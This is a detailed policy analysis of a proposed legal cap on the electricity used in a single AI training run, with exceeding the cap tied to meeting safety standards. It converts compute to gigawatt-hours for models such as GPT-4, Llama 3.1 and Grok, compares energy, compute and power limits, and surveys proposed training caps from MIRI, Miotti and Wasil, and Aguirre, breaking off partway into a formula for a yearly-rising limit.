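# Capping the energy used per AI training run and tying the limit to safety standards

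## What would an energy cap on AI training do, and what is it for?

An energy cap on AI training is a legal limit on the electricity a developer may use to train one AI model. If the cap is tied to safety, only developers who have first met a safety standard may exceed it. A safety standard here is a written requirement on tests, security and safeguards that a regulator can use to judge developers. There is no known law of this kind, so any assessment of the idea has to draw on the most similar rules, which are limits measured in computing operations, safety duties for developers of large models, and electricity rules for data centres.

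### What happens in a training run

Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A training run is the computation that produces or updates those values. In rough outline, the software training a language model gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A large run repeats this cycle over a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet, on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

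Developers call this first large phase pre-training. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour and reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Both phases change the parameters, so both are training. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, without changing the parameters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, says post-training takes far less computation than pre-training, but this description is out of date because developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning.

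A training run's compute is the total amount of calculation it involves. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Legislators often use the figure 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), whereas compute is a total, like the distance a car has travelled. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) states that the compute a run needs depends on the number of parameters, the volume of data, how often the run reuses that data, and the training algorithm.

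Power is the rate at which a data centre draws electricity, measured in watts or megawatts. Energy is the total it draws over a period, measured in kilowatt-hours or gigawatt-hours (GWh). One GWh is a million kilowatt-hours. A group of machines that draws 20 megawatts uses 10 GWh in 500 hours, or about three weeks.

### Why the size of a run matters

Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, formulas fitted to past runs that relate training compute to "loss", the model's error on data it has not seen. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute, parameters and data grow together, but it is harder to predict what a model with a lower loss will be able to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of simple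 arithmetic, then performance jumped when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article argues that these scores are often the ones that matter, because a sum is either right or wrong.

The size of a training run gives a regulator a rough idea, before training starts, of how strong the model will be, but a poor idea of which specific tasks it will be able to do. The rough idea also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Research that the article cites found that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a run would achieve as much as one about two and a half times its size would have a year earlier. Sastry and colleagues also point out that some specialised systems perform impressively on far less compute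 than the leading general models, and they list narrow but dangerous models of that sort among the limits of any rule based on compute.

### Cap, threshold and permission

Rules about large training runs often contain a number, and the number alone does not show what sort of rule it is.

A cap forbids any training run above the limit, whoever the developer is. *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, a list of possible measures from the campaign group PauseAI, includes a maximum number of operations for new models. It lists that maximum separately from a licence to train and from proof of safety before training.

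A threshold imposes duties, such as reporting or testing, on a developer who crosses it, but does not by itself forbid training the model. The European Union's AI Act works this way. As *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

Under a permission rule, a developer may exceed the limit only after meeting set conditions. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a federal AI department whose rules would require firms to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Approval before deployment lets the training go ahead, whereas the safety condition on an energy cap would have to apply before the run started, or at least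 before it passed the limit.

How much harm a badly chosen number does depends on which of these forms the rule takes. If a threshold is too low, some developers do unnecessary paperwork. If a permission line is too low, applications pile up at the regulator, and if a cap is too low, it stops useful work outright. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that training compute is an imprecise sign of danger, and that legislators should therefore use it as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. That argument fits a threshold but is hard to reconcile with a cap, which blocks a training run without any closer scrutiny. A permission rule falls between the two, provided the regulator actually examines the case.

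Suppose a developer must notify the regulator before any training run above 10 GWh and needs permission to take a run above 100 GWh, which the regulator grants only to developers who meet the safety standard. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them. The 10 GWh line is a threshold. The 100 GWh line is a permission rule, but it works as a cap for a developer who cannot or will not meet the standard.

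A cluster drawing 100 megawatts uses 100 GWh in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 222* (2025), a staff analysis of a disclosure bill, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 50 GWh. The figure comes second-hand from an investment firm, so it deserves caution. If it is right, GPT-4 would have required notice but not permission. Because the rule counts total energy, a developer could not avoid it by training more slowly at a smaller site. At 20 megawatts, a run reaches 100 GWh after 5,000 hours, or about seven months.

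### What the rule could be for

One possible purpose is to slow the growth of the most capable systems. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the training compute of notable and frontier (leading-edge) models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If capability increases with the size of the largest runs, a cap would slow the leading developers without restricting ordinary research. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could use compute to change the overall pace of AI progress, and that caps could be enforced by physically limiting the connections between chips. They present these as illustrations, and the paper's many authors disagree about which, if any, would be desirable.

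A legislator might care less about the pace of AI development than about making developers show that a run is safe before they start it. PauseAI argues for acting this early because a rule on training keeps a dangerous model from existing, while a rule on release leaves it on the developer's servers, where a thief could copy it or an experiment could go wrong. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the developer's evidence has to come from smaller or earlier models and from forecasts, which tend to miss sudden jumps in ability like those seen in GPT-3. For this purpose, the energy limit only has to identify the runs to examine, and the safety standard has to provide the protection.

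The remaining purpose is to limit electricity use. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects a share of 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to the California committee's analysis. A limit per training run would do little to slow that growth, because it does not restrict the number of runs or cover inference. Under the example rule, a developer could make twenty runs of 9 GWh each, using 180 GWh in all, without ever sending a notice. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer queries. That is roughly 310 GWh a year, three times the example rule's upper line. The paper instead proposes a market in tradable allowances that covers deployment and aims to lower emissions and improve access for small firms and universities.

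A fixed energy cap can limit a training run's demand on the grid while still letting capability grow. Suppose a developer makes a 90 GWh run, replaces its chips with new ones that perform twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour, and makes another 90 GWh run. The second run uses no more electricity than the first, but it gives the second model twice the compute, so the same cap no longer holds back capability as a regulator may have intended. Similar efficiency gains have been happening for years. Bornstein and Bedi, citing the research group Epoch AI, report that the energy used to train frontier models has grown 2.4 times a year since 2020, well below the four- to fivefold annual growth in compute. The two rates cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the compute obtainable from a fixed amount of electricity has been growing by roughly 1.7 to 2.1 times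 a year.

Combining an energy cap with permission to exceed it suits a rule meant to require proof of safety before training much better than one meant to save electricity or slow the leading developers. Suppose the regulator finds a developer's safety evidence convincing and lets it use 500 GWh. A safety rule has then worked as intended. The permission makes no sense in a rule about electricity, since training a safe model uses as much power as training an unsafe one, and it is a loophole in a rule meant to slow the leading developers.

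If safety is the main aim, the choice to measure electricity needs its own justification. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, gives part of one, arguing that governments already approve, restrict and modify energy projects, and that energy consumption is a direct and measurable sign of how heavily someone is using AI. But that argument relies on control over infrastructure, which applies to whole sites, and a site's meter does not show which training run used the electricity. Sastry and colleagues hold that compute can be measured, reported and verified easily, in which case an electricity figure would add less.

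### Whether any such law exists

No law or bill found by early December 2026 caps the electricity used by a single training run, although a state, European or Chinese draft would be easier to miss than an American federal one. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, includes data-centre bills that would make operators disclose their consumption, pay the full cost of their energy demands, or meet efficiency standards in return for tax benefits. A developer could comply with all of these and still train a model of any size.

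The proposal combines parts of three kinds of existing rule. Compute thresholds, such as the one in the AI Act, show how a limit can apply to a particular model and its training. Safety duties for developers of large models, such as capability evaluations and incident monitoring, could serve as the conditions attached to the cap. The measure of energy use comes from electricity rules for data centres, such as the European Union's requirement that operators of centres above a certain size report their annual consumption. California's AB 222, in the version before the committee in May 2025, would have required developers to publish the megawatt-hours that went into any model above 10^25 operations, but it did not cap them.

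Two federal bills of 2026 each contain a good part of the combination of an energy cap and safety standards. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres, which it defines partly by a 20-megawatt threshold, until Congress has passed laws that include federal safety review of AI products before release. It would not restrict training runs on existing machines. Only Congress can meet the bill's condition, so a developer could not lift the ban for itself, even with an excellent safety record. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would pause the training of systems at or above 10^25 operations until the new department has its staff and safety rules in place, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. This threshold is based on operations rather than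 electricity use.

Congress has so far been more willing to decide who pays for the electricity than to restrict its use. Hale (2026) reports in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* that the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns the cost of grid upgrades, by 417 votes to 3. In March, most lawmakers of both parties rejected a data-centre moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). The November elections have since given Democrats majorities in both chambers, after a campaign in which data centres were a major issue. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judge in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take.

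## How much energy does a training run use, and what would a limit in kilowatt-hours allow?

The electricity a training run uses depends on its compute and on hardware efficiency, which is the number of operations performed per joule, counting the energy used by servers, networking and cooling. Anyone setting a limit in kilowatt-hours needs to know both. The limit affects AI development by restricting compute, and the amount of compute it allows varies severalfold depending on the developer's chips.

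### From operations to kilowatt-hours

The conversion is short:

energy = (training compute ÷ speed achieved per chip) × power per chip

Dividing the run's total operations by the operations one chip completes per second gives the chip-seconds required, which is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds each one runs. Multiplying the chip-seconds by the power per chip in watts, including each chip's share of the power used by the server, network and building, gives the energy in joules. Dividing that by 3.6 million converts it to kilowatt-hours.

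This example uses a run of 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that by July 2024 this chip supplied more than half the computing performance of the machines surveyed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and not the 2024 paper of the same name, puts the H100's peak speed close to 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips work well below their peak speed during training because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for the results of earlier calculations. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the electricity research institute EPRI with forecasts from Epoch AI, reports that large runs usually achieve 30% to 40% of the peak. At 40%, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

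The power figure comes from the same paper. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a common server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. In a large cluster, further overheads bring the total to about 1,500 watts per chip. That matches the Memphis data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which drew 150 megawatts when it had 100,000 H100s.

With those inputs, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the run uses about 104 GWh. H100s therefore perform roughly 10^24 operations per GWh.

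On this hardware, the example rule's two thresholds happen to fall near ones that governments have already used. The rule requires notice at 10 GWh, which corresponds to about 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold. It requires permission at 100 GWh, or about 10^26 operations. As *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes, a 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government of runs above that figure. The order has since been revoked. The match holds only for one generation of chips.

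The 104 GWh figure is also approximate. If the chips achieve 30% of their peak speed instead of 40%, the same run needs 139 GWh. The figure also assumes 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which is the cluster's power use at full load. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers average about 70% of their rated power. At that level, and 40% of peak speed, the run needs 73 GWh. A reasonable estimate for 10^26 operations on H100s is between 70 and 140 GWh.

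### Estimates for named models

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the formula because Meta has published unusually full details of its training. The Joint Research Centre study reports that training used 16,384 H100s and about 4 × 10^25 operations, and EPRI puts the training time at 90 days. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would draw about 25 megawatts and use 53 GWh over 90 days. From the number of operations, the formula gives 42 GWh with the chips at 40% of peak speed and 56 GWh at 30%.

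OpenAI trained GPT-4 on an older chip, the Nvidia A100, and reportedly used about 25,000 of them. EPRI puts the cluster's power at 22 megawatts and the run's length at 90 to 100 days, which gives 48 to 53 GWh at full power. That agrees with the 50 GWh in the California committee's analysis. The formula gives 39 to 52 GWh for an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Hardware and time | Estimated energy | Under the example rule |
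|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 22 MW for 90–100 days | 48–53 GWh at full power | Notice |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10^25 | about 25 MW for 90 days | 53 GWh at full power | Notice |
| Grok 3 | 4 × 10^26 | 150 MW for perhaps 120 days | 432 GWh at full power | Permission |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 246 million H100-hours | 310 GWh at average power | Permission |

For xAI's Grok 3, the formula gives 417 GWh if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, close to the 432 GWh obtained from power and time. At 70% of full power, the run would have used nearer 300 GWh. Outsiders often estimate a model's compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, so the two methods may not be independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

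The H100 rule of thumb fits Grok 4 less well. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 GWh. It starts from 246 million H100-hours at 700 watts, multiplies by 2.03 for the other equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then takes three quarters of the result because average draw is below the peak. Applying the rule of thumb to Epoch AI's compute estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations gives about 520 GWh. Part of the gap is the difference between average and full power. The rest comes from chip speed. Epoch AI's estimates of chip-hours and compute imply that each chip achieved about 5.6 × 10^14 operations per second, or 56% of its 16-bit peak, well above EPRI's usual range. Lower-precision arithmetic or an error in either estimate could explain the high speed.

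The estimates for the two Grok models are also inconsistent. Running 100,000 chips for 120 days would put Grok 3 at 288 million chip-hours, more than Epoch AI estimates for its larger successor. Epoch AI warns that its figures rest largely on vague public statements from xAI. Both models are so far above 100 GWh that this uncertainty would not change their treatment under the example rule, but it would for a run that outsiders estimated at 80 or 120 GWh.

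A model trained with relatively little energy can still be strong. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and EPRI reports that V3 matched or beat the Meta model on standard tests. V3's training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 4 GWh by the rule of thumb. EPRI estimates that the run needed around 3 megawatts, and at that rate it would have taken 139 days to reach even the notice line. Under the example rule, Meta would have had to notify the regulator about Llama 3.1 405B, but DeepSeek could have trained V3 without doing so.

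### The same compute on different chips

Training GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B took about the same amount of electricity, but the Llama run did about twice as much computation, mostly because its chips were more efficient. If every chip runs at 30% of its peak speed, 10^26 operations would take about 260 GWh on A100s with the overheads of GPT-4's cluster, and 139 GWh on H100s. Nvidia's next chip, the B200, is about 62% more efficient than the H100 according to EPRI, which would cut this to about 86 GWh if the overheads grow in proportion.

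With a 100 GWh limit, a developer could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations on A100s, 7 × 10^25 on H100s, or 1.2 × 10^26 on B200s before needing permission. A developer with B200s could therefore do three times as much training as one with A100s. An energy limit is strictest for developers with the oldest chips, even though having slower chips doesn't make them more dangerous. Those developers might be universities, small firms, or anyone whom export controls keep from buying the latest chips.

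Engineering skill widens the gap. The Joint Research Centre study reports that language-model training achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed. One developer could therefore get three times as much compute as another from the same chips and the same amount of electricity. Chips still draw power while waiting for data, and that energy is included in the metered total.

### How fast the inputs are changing

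EPRI finds that the compute of the leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. It estimates that energy efficiency rose 26% a year across 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, and 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips since 2019, though the second estimate is less certain because the sample is so small. For its forecast, EPRI assumes that efficiency will grow 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure is the average of the two trends, and the higher one also assumes that a switch to 8-bit arithmetic will double efficiency over five years.

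EPRI also needs the length of a run to calculate power from compute, because spreading the same work over more days lowers the power required. In its worked example, each year compute grows fourfold, runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient, so power grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold. The energy calculation doesn't need the length. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, the energy of a leading run grows threefold a year, somewhat faster than the 2.4-fold growth since 2020 that Bornstein and Bedi report.

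EPRI projects that the largest runs will need 1 to 2 gigawatts each by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A 2028 run at full power for 150 days would use 3,600 to 7,200 GWh, or 36 to 72 times the example rule's upper line. The forecast does not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much electricity, and EPRI says growth in compute must slow eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s.

More recent figures broadly support the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) reports that compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Epoch AI, updated July 2026) says that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year and could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest power capacity at a single site has doubled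 every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, and Pilz and colleagues found 34% for whole AI supercomputers.

Individual models can depart from the trend. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, and expected larger runs to return once the company worked out how to scale up post-training. Developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute in total, because of experiments. Final runs made up less than a quarter of research and development compute at the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures. The limit would therefore not cover most of a developer's research electricity unless the rule defined a run to include experiments.

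### How a fixed limit loosens

If the limit stays at 100 GWh while hardware efficiency improves by 40% a year, the same electricity will allow 1.4^5, or 5.4, times as much compute after five years. A limit that held H100 owners to about 10^26 operations would then allow about 5.4 × 10^26 on the latest chips, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4. The five-year factor is 4.2 at EPRI's lower rate of 33% a year and 8.1 at its upper rate of 52%.

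Physical limits will not stop processors from becoming more efficient any time soon. EPRI cites research estimating that processors of the present kind could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient. Even a 50-fold gain would take ten years if efficiency improved by 50% a year, or fifteen years at 30%. Other possible savings are smaller. Eliminating all building overhead would cut electricity use at Google's data centres by at most about 9%, and perfect use of the chips would reduce the energy needed by at most a factor of about 2.5.

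Better algorithms also loosen a fixed energy limit, because they achieve the same capability with less compute. EPRI estimates that the algorithmic efficiency of language models has improved about threefold a year over the past decade. Combined with a 40% yearly gain in hardware efficiency, this cuts the electricity needed for a given capability by a factor of 4.2 each year. To keep a limit that starts at 100 GWh from allowing more capable models over time, the regulator would have to lower it to about 24 GWh after one year, 6 GWh after two and 1.4 GWh after three.

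| Yearly fall in the compute needed for the same capability | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (holds compute constant) | 71 GWh | 51 GWh | 36 GWh |
| 2.5-fold | 29 GWh | 8 GWh | 2.3 GWh |
| 3-fold | 24 GWh | 6 GWh | 1.4 GWh |
| 10-fold | 7 GWh | 0.5 GWh | 0.04 GWh |

The 2.5-fold row uses the nine-month doubling given earlier. The tenfold row is a stress test, not a measured rate. It treats DeepSeek-V3's advantage over Llama 3.1 405B as one year's progress, but this is a single pair of models, and one of them may have been inefficient for its time. EPRI says only that DeepSeek may have sped up the existing trend.

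Improvements made after pre-training add to the uncertainty. The 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds* cites research in which such methods raised capability by as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. When that paper appeared, the extra training usually cost around 1% as much as the original run. If a new method gave every developer a gain equivalent to five times the compute, a regulator would have to cut a 100 GWh limit to 20 GWh immediately to hold capability constant.

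Limits this low would affect far more than the leading laboratories. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 1.4 GWh is about 930,000 H100-hours, enough to run a thousand chips for 39 days. At about two dollars an hour, the rental price Epoch AI uses, that would cost under two million dollars, and newer chips would lower the cost further. After three years, a regulator that kept its original capability standard would be ruling on permission requests from start-ups and university groups.

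Even so, a fixed limit would restrain the leading developers. If recent trends continued without one, each year they would use 4.2 times as much compute and get three times as much from each operation, a combined gain of about 12.6-fold. Under a fixed energy limit, the annual gain would be 4.2-fold because developers could no longer progress by using more electricity, assuming the limit didn't change the pace of efficiency research. Over three years, what developers could achieve with 100 GWh would still grow by the equivalent of a 74-fold increase in compute.

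Whether that makes the limit too loose depends on its purpose. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as helping to build a weapon, has reason to keep lowering the limit. But the Joint Research Centre study recommends using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising them as the leading runs grow. With energy use per run tripling each year, a regulator following this advice would raise a limit of 100 GWh to 300 GWh after one year and 900 GWh after two. The study also advises lowering a threshold only as a last resort, since that could bring many old models into scope, and prefers other rules for abilities that now take less computing power to achieve.

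I find no single number that would work for both a permission rule based on danger, which should tighten over time, and one based on being at the frontier, which should loosen.

### Energy, operations or power

A legislator could write the limit in kilowatt-hours, in operations, or in megawatts.

| | Energy | Compute | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Ordinary meters, though they cover sites and not runs | Calculation from chip records or model size | Meters and equipment ratings, again by site |
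| Low-precision arithmetic | Allows more operations under the same limit | Changes the count little, but the rule must define an operation | Allows more operations per second |
| Link to capability | Shifts with hardware and algorithms | Shifts with algorithms | Shifts with hardware, algorithms and run length |
| Easiest way round | Buy newer chips | Use arithmetic outside the definition | Train for longer |

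Electricity is the easiest of the three to meter, at least for a whole site. No instrument measures a run's total operations, but the Joint Research Centre study describes two ways to calculate them. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of that peak they achieved. The other uses the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to pass through the network and about four more to work out the corrections, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. Across models, the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two.

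That error is no worse than the uncertainty in converting operations to energy. A developer can also estimate the operations before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data, but forecasting the electricity requires that same estimate plus assumptions about chips, cooling and speed. Metering therefore favors an energy limit mostly after the run has begun, which is late for a rule that requires permission in advance.

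Low-precision arithmetic affects energy limits and operation limits differently. A computer can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, much as a person can round to more or fewer decimal places. Halving the bits typically doubles the operations a chip performs per second. The Joint Research Centre study finds that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. A count of operations therefore remains a reasonable guide to capability when developers switch formats, but energy use does not, because moving from 16-bit to 8-bit could nearly double the operations that 100 GWh allows. EPRI doubts, however, that developers would get the full doubling in practice.

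An energy limit has an advantage over a FLOP limit when developers make more radical changes to how networks compute. Some experimental networks replace most multiplications with additions on one-bit values, and the Joint Research Centre study cites energy savings of 8.8 to 38.8 times on those operations. A developer might argue that these additions are not floating-point operations and do not count towards a FLOP limit. The study proposes counting the operations actually performed, but that requires a definition of what counts, and developers will look for loopholes in it. An energy limit needs no such definition. Developers using these networks could do much more training under an energy limit, but the energy they used would still count towards it.

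Compute is also more directly linked to capability than energy is, since scaling laws hold regardless of the hardware used. A limit in kilowatt-hours depends on hardware efficiency, which has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. The Joint Research Centre study similarly objects to thresholds based on the cost of training because regulators would have to adjust them every year for cheaper computing as well as for better algorithms. Energy limits would need similar adjustments for hardware efficiency, which improves by 33% to 52% a year on EPRI's assumptions.

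A limit on power does not limit how long a run lasts. At 100 megawatts, a developer can use 72 GWh in 30 days or 876 GWh in a year. EPRI cites research that a run should last no longer than 14 to 15 months, because a rival who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. A 15-month run at 100 megawatts would use about 1,100 GWh, more than four times as much as a 100-day run. If the limit applied to each site, a developer could also get around it by splitting the run across several sites. Google has already trained its Gemini models across data centres in several metropolitan areas.

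An energy limit does not restrict the size of the cluster. A developer can use 100 GWh by running a 10-megawatt cluster for nearly 14 months or a one-gigawatt cluster for 100 hours. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If each H100 equivalent performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the whole site would complete 10^26 operations in under two days.

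Power draw also affects enforcement. A cluster drawing a gigawatt passes the example rule's notice line after ten hours and its permission line less than four days later. A regulator that relied on monthly electricity bills would learn of the breach after the model had been trained. At 20 megawatts the same run would take seven months, leaving the regulator time to ask questions and stop it. A limit on power would therefore give regulators more time to act, even though it is a poor measure of the finished model.

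### Revising the limit, or pairing it with a compute limit

Scheduled cuts to the limit could offset gains in hardware efficiency. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, cutting the limit by 29% a year keeps the permitted amount of compute constant. A limit of 100 GWh would fall to 71, 51, 36, 26 and then 19 GWh after five years. Developers could plan their runs around the schedule.

The schedule would depend on an accurate forecast of energy efficiency. If efficiency actually grew by 26% a year, the permitted compute would shrink by about 40% over the five years, even though no one had decided to reduce it. If it grew by 52%, the permitted compute would rise by half. Progress also comes in jumps when new chips arrive. Epoch AI's figures on performance per dollar, which is a different measure from energy efficiency, were nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as developers moved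 to the generation that includes the B200. Under a schedule based on new chips, a developer still using H100s after five years could do less than a fifth of the training that the original limit allowed.

Reviews of algorithmic progress are harder to schedule. The Joint Research Centre study notes that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly and that testing algorithmic efficiency at the scale of the leading models is prohibitively expensive. Instead of fixed review dates, it favours having a permanent expert body assess progress continuously. That body could react faster, but developers would find it harder to plan and could try to influence its decisions by choosing what to disclose and when. The study suggests that regulators publish expected ranges in advance and keep an emergency procedure for surprises.

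A paired limit would require permission for any run that exceeds either 100 GWh or 10^26 operations. At 40% of peak speed on H100s, a run would reach both thresholds at nearly the same point. On B200s, 10^26 operations take about 64 GWh, so the compute threshold applies first and developers can no longer use the chips' greater efficiency to do more training without permission. On A100s, the energy threshold applies first, at about 4 × 10^25 operations or a little more, so developers using older hardware would remain at a disadvantage unless the regulator raised that threshold.

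As chips became more efficient, fewer runs would reach the energy limit before the compute limit. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, a run of 10^26 operations would need only about 19 GWh after five years. The energy limit would then mainly serve to catch computation that the compute definition missed and to check the developer's figures. If a developer reported 10^25 operations and 200 GWh, the regulator would have good reason to ask what the energy had been used for. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and their known or estimated energy consumption, so using both limits would not require a wholly new kind of record.

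Pairing the energy limit with a compute threshold doesn't account for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If that efficiency tripled every year, a developer could reach the original level of capability with 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. The regulator would still have to lower the compute threshold or test models directly for dangerous abilities. But it would have to estimate only one changing quantity instead of two, and that quantity, algorithmic efficiency, affects what a model can do.

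## Which caps on training have been proposed?

The main proposals for capping training runs would limit the number of computing operations rather than the energy used, and the highest proposed limit is a thousand times the lowest. A newer alternative would limit the share of a company's computing used to make AI more capable.

### Fixed limits on a run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP,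 which the coalition could monitor and pause. Smaller runs would need no approval.

People could keep using older models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers could also post-train them, up to a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Without that second limit, a developer could take the strongest model available and train it further with nearly 10^24 FLOP.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the numbers. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly but, like PauseAI, wants a rule that applies before a dangerous model exists. Because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, MIRI chose a limit far below the leading models of 2025. It considered those models not yet dangerous in the way superintelligence would be, but possibly close to abilities such as automating AI research. Two models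 near the frontier, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, would have exceeded the limit. MIRI also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and better algorithms would make a 10^24 run more capable in the meantime. It set the lower threshold at 10^22 so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

MIRI accepts that a limit this low is hard to police. It calculates that 16 H100s, the cluster size at which monitoring would begin, could reach 10^24 operations in two years. This assumes that each chip runs at its full 16-bit speed, about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the run would take five years.

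An earlier draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil also bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, but starts regulating at 10^21. Between the two thresholds, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and forecasts of dangerous abilities. The member states would review the ban at least once a year. The draft defines a floating-point operation as a 32-bit one, which could weaken enforcement. Large runs mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so on a literal reading most of their computation would not count.

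Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes a training cap of 10^27 FLOP in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. No known model had used that much compute when he wrote. He describes the cap as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and relies on liability and licensing to control less powerful systems. Because more computation can also make a system more capable while it runs, he adds a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on inference, which he equates to about 100,000 H100s.

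The essay's *Appendixes* describe how governments could introduce the cap in four steps:

1. The US government asks companies that are based in the country, do business there or use chips made there to stop any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP.
2. Within about a year, US rules require developers to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chipmakers add controls so that a connected cluster faster than 10^18 FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote authority to go on computing.
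3. The United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.
4. The chips report their use directly to the agency. It can lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers can offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

In all three designs, governments or an international body would lift the ban for everyone at once. MIRI allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but a developer with excellent safety evidence could not earn permission to exceed the top limit. An energy cap with a safety condition would be more permissive in this respect, and more closely resembles the band below MIRI's ban, where an authority rules on each run.

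### A limit that grows every year

A 2023 proposal would let the largest permitted run grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this comes to 58% a year, or a hundredfold in a decade. The limit for any year is:

maximum FLOP = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022))

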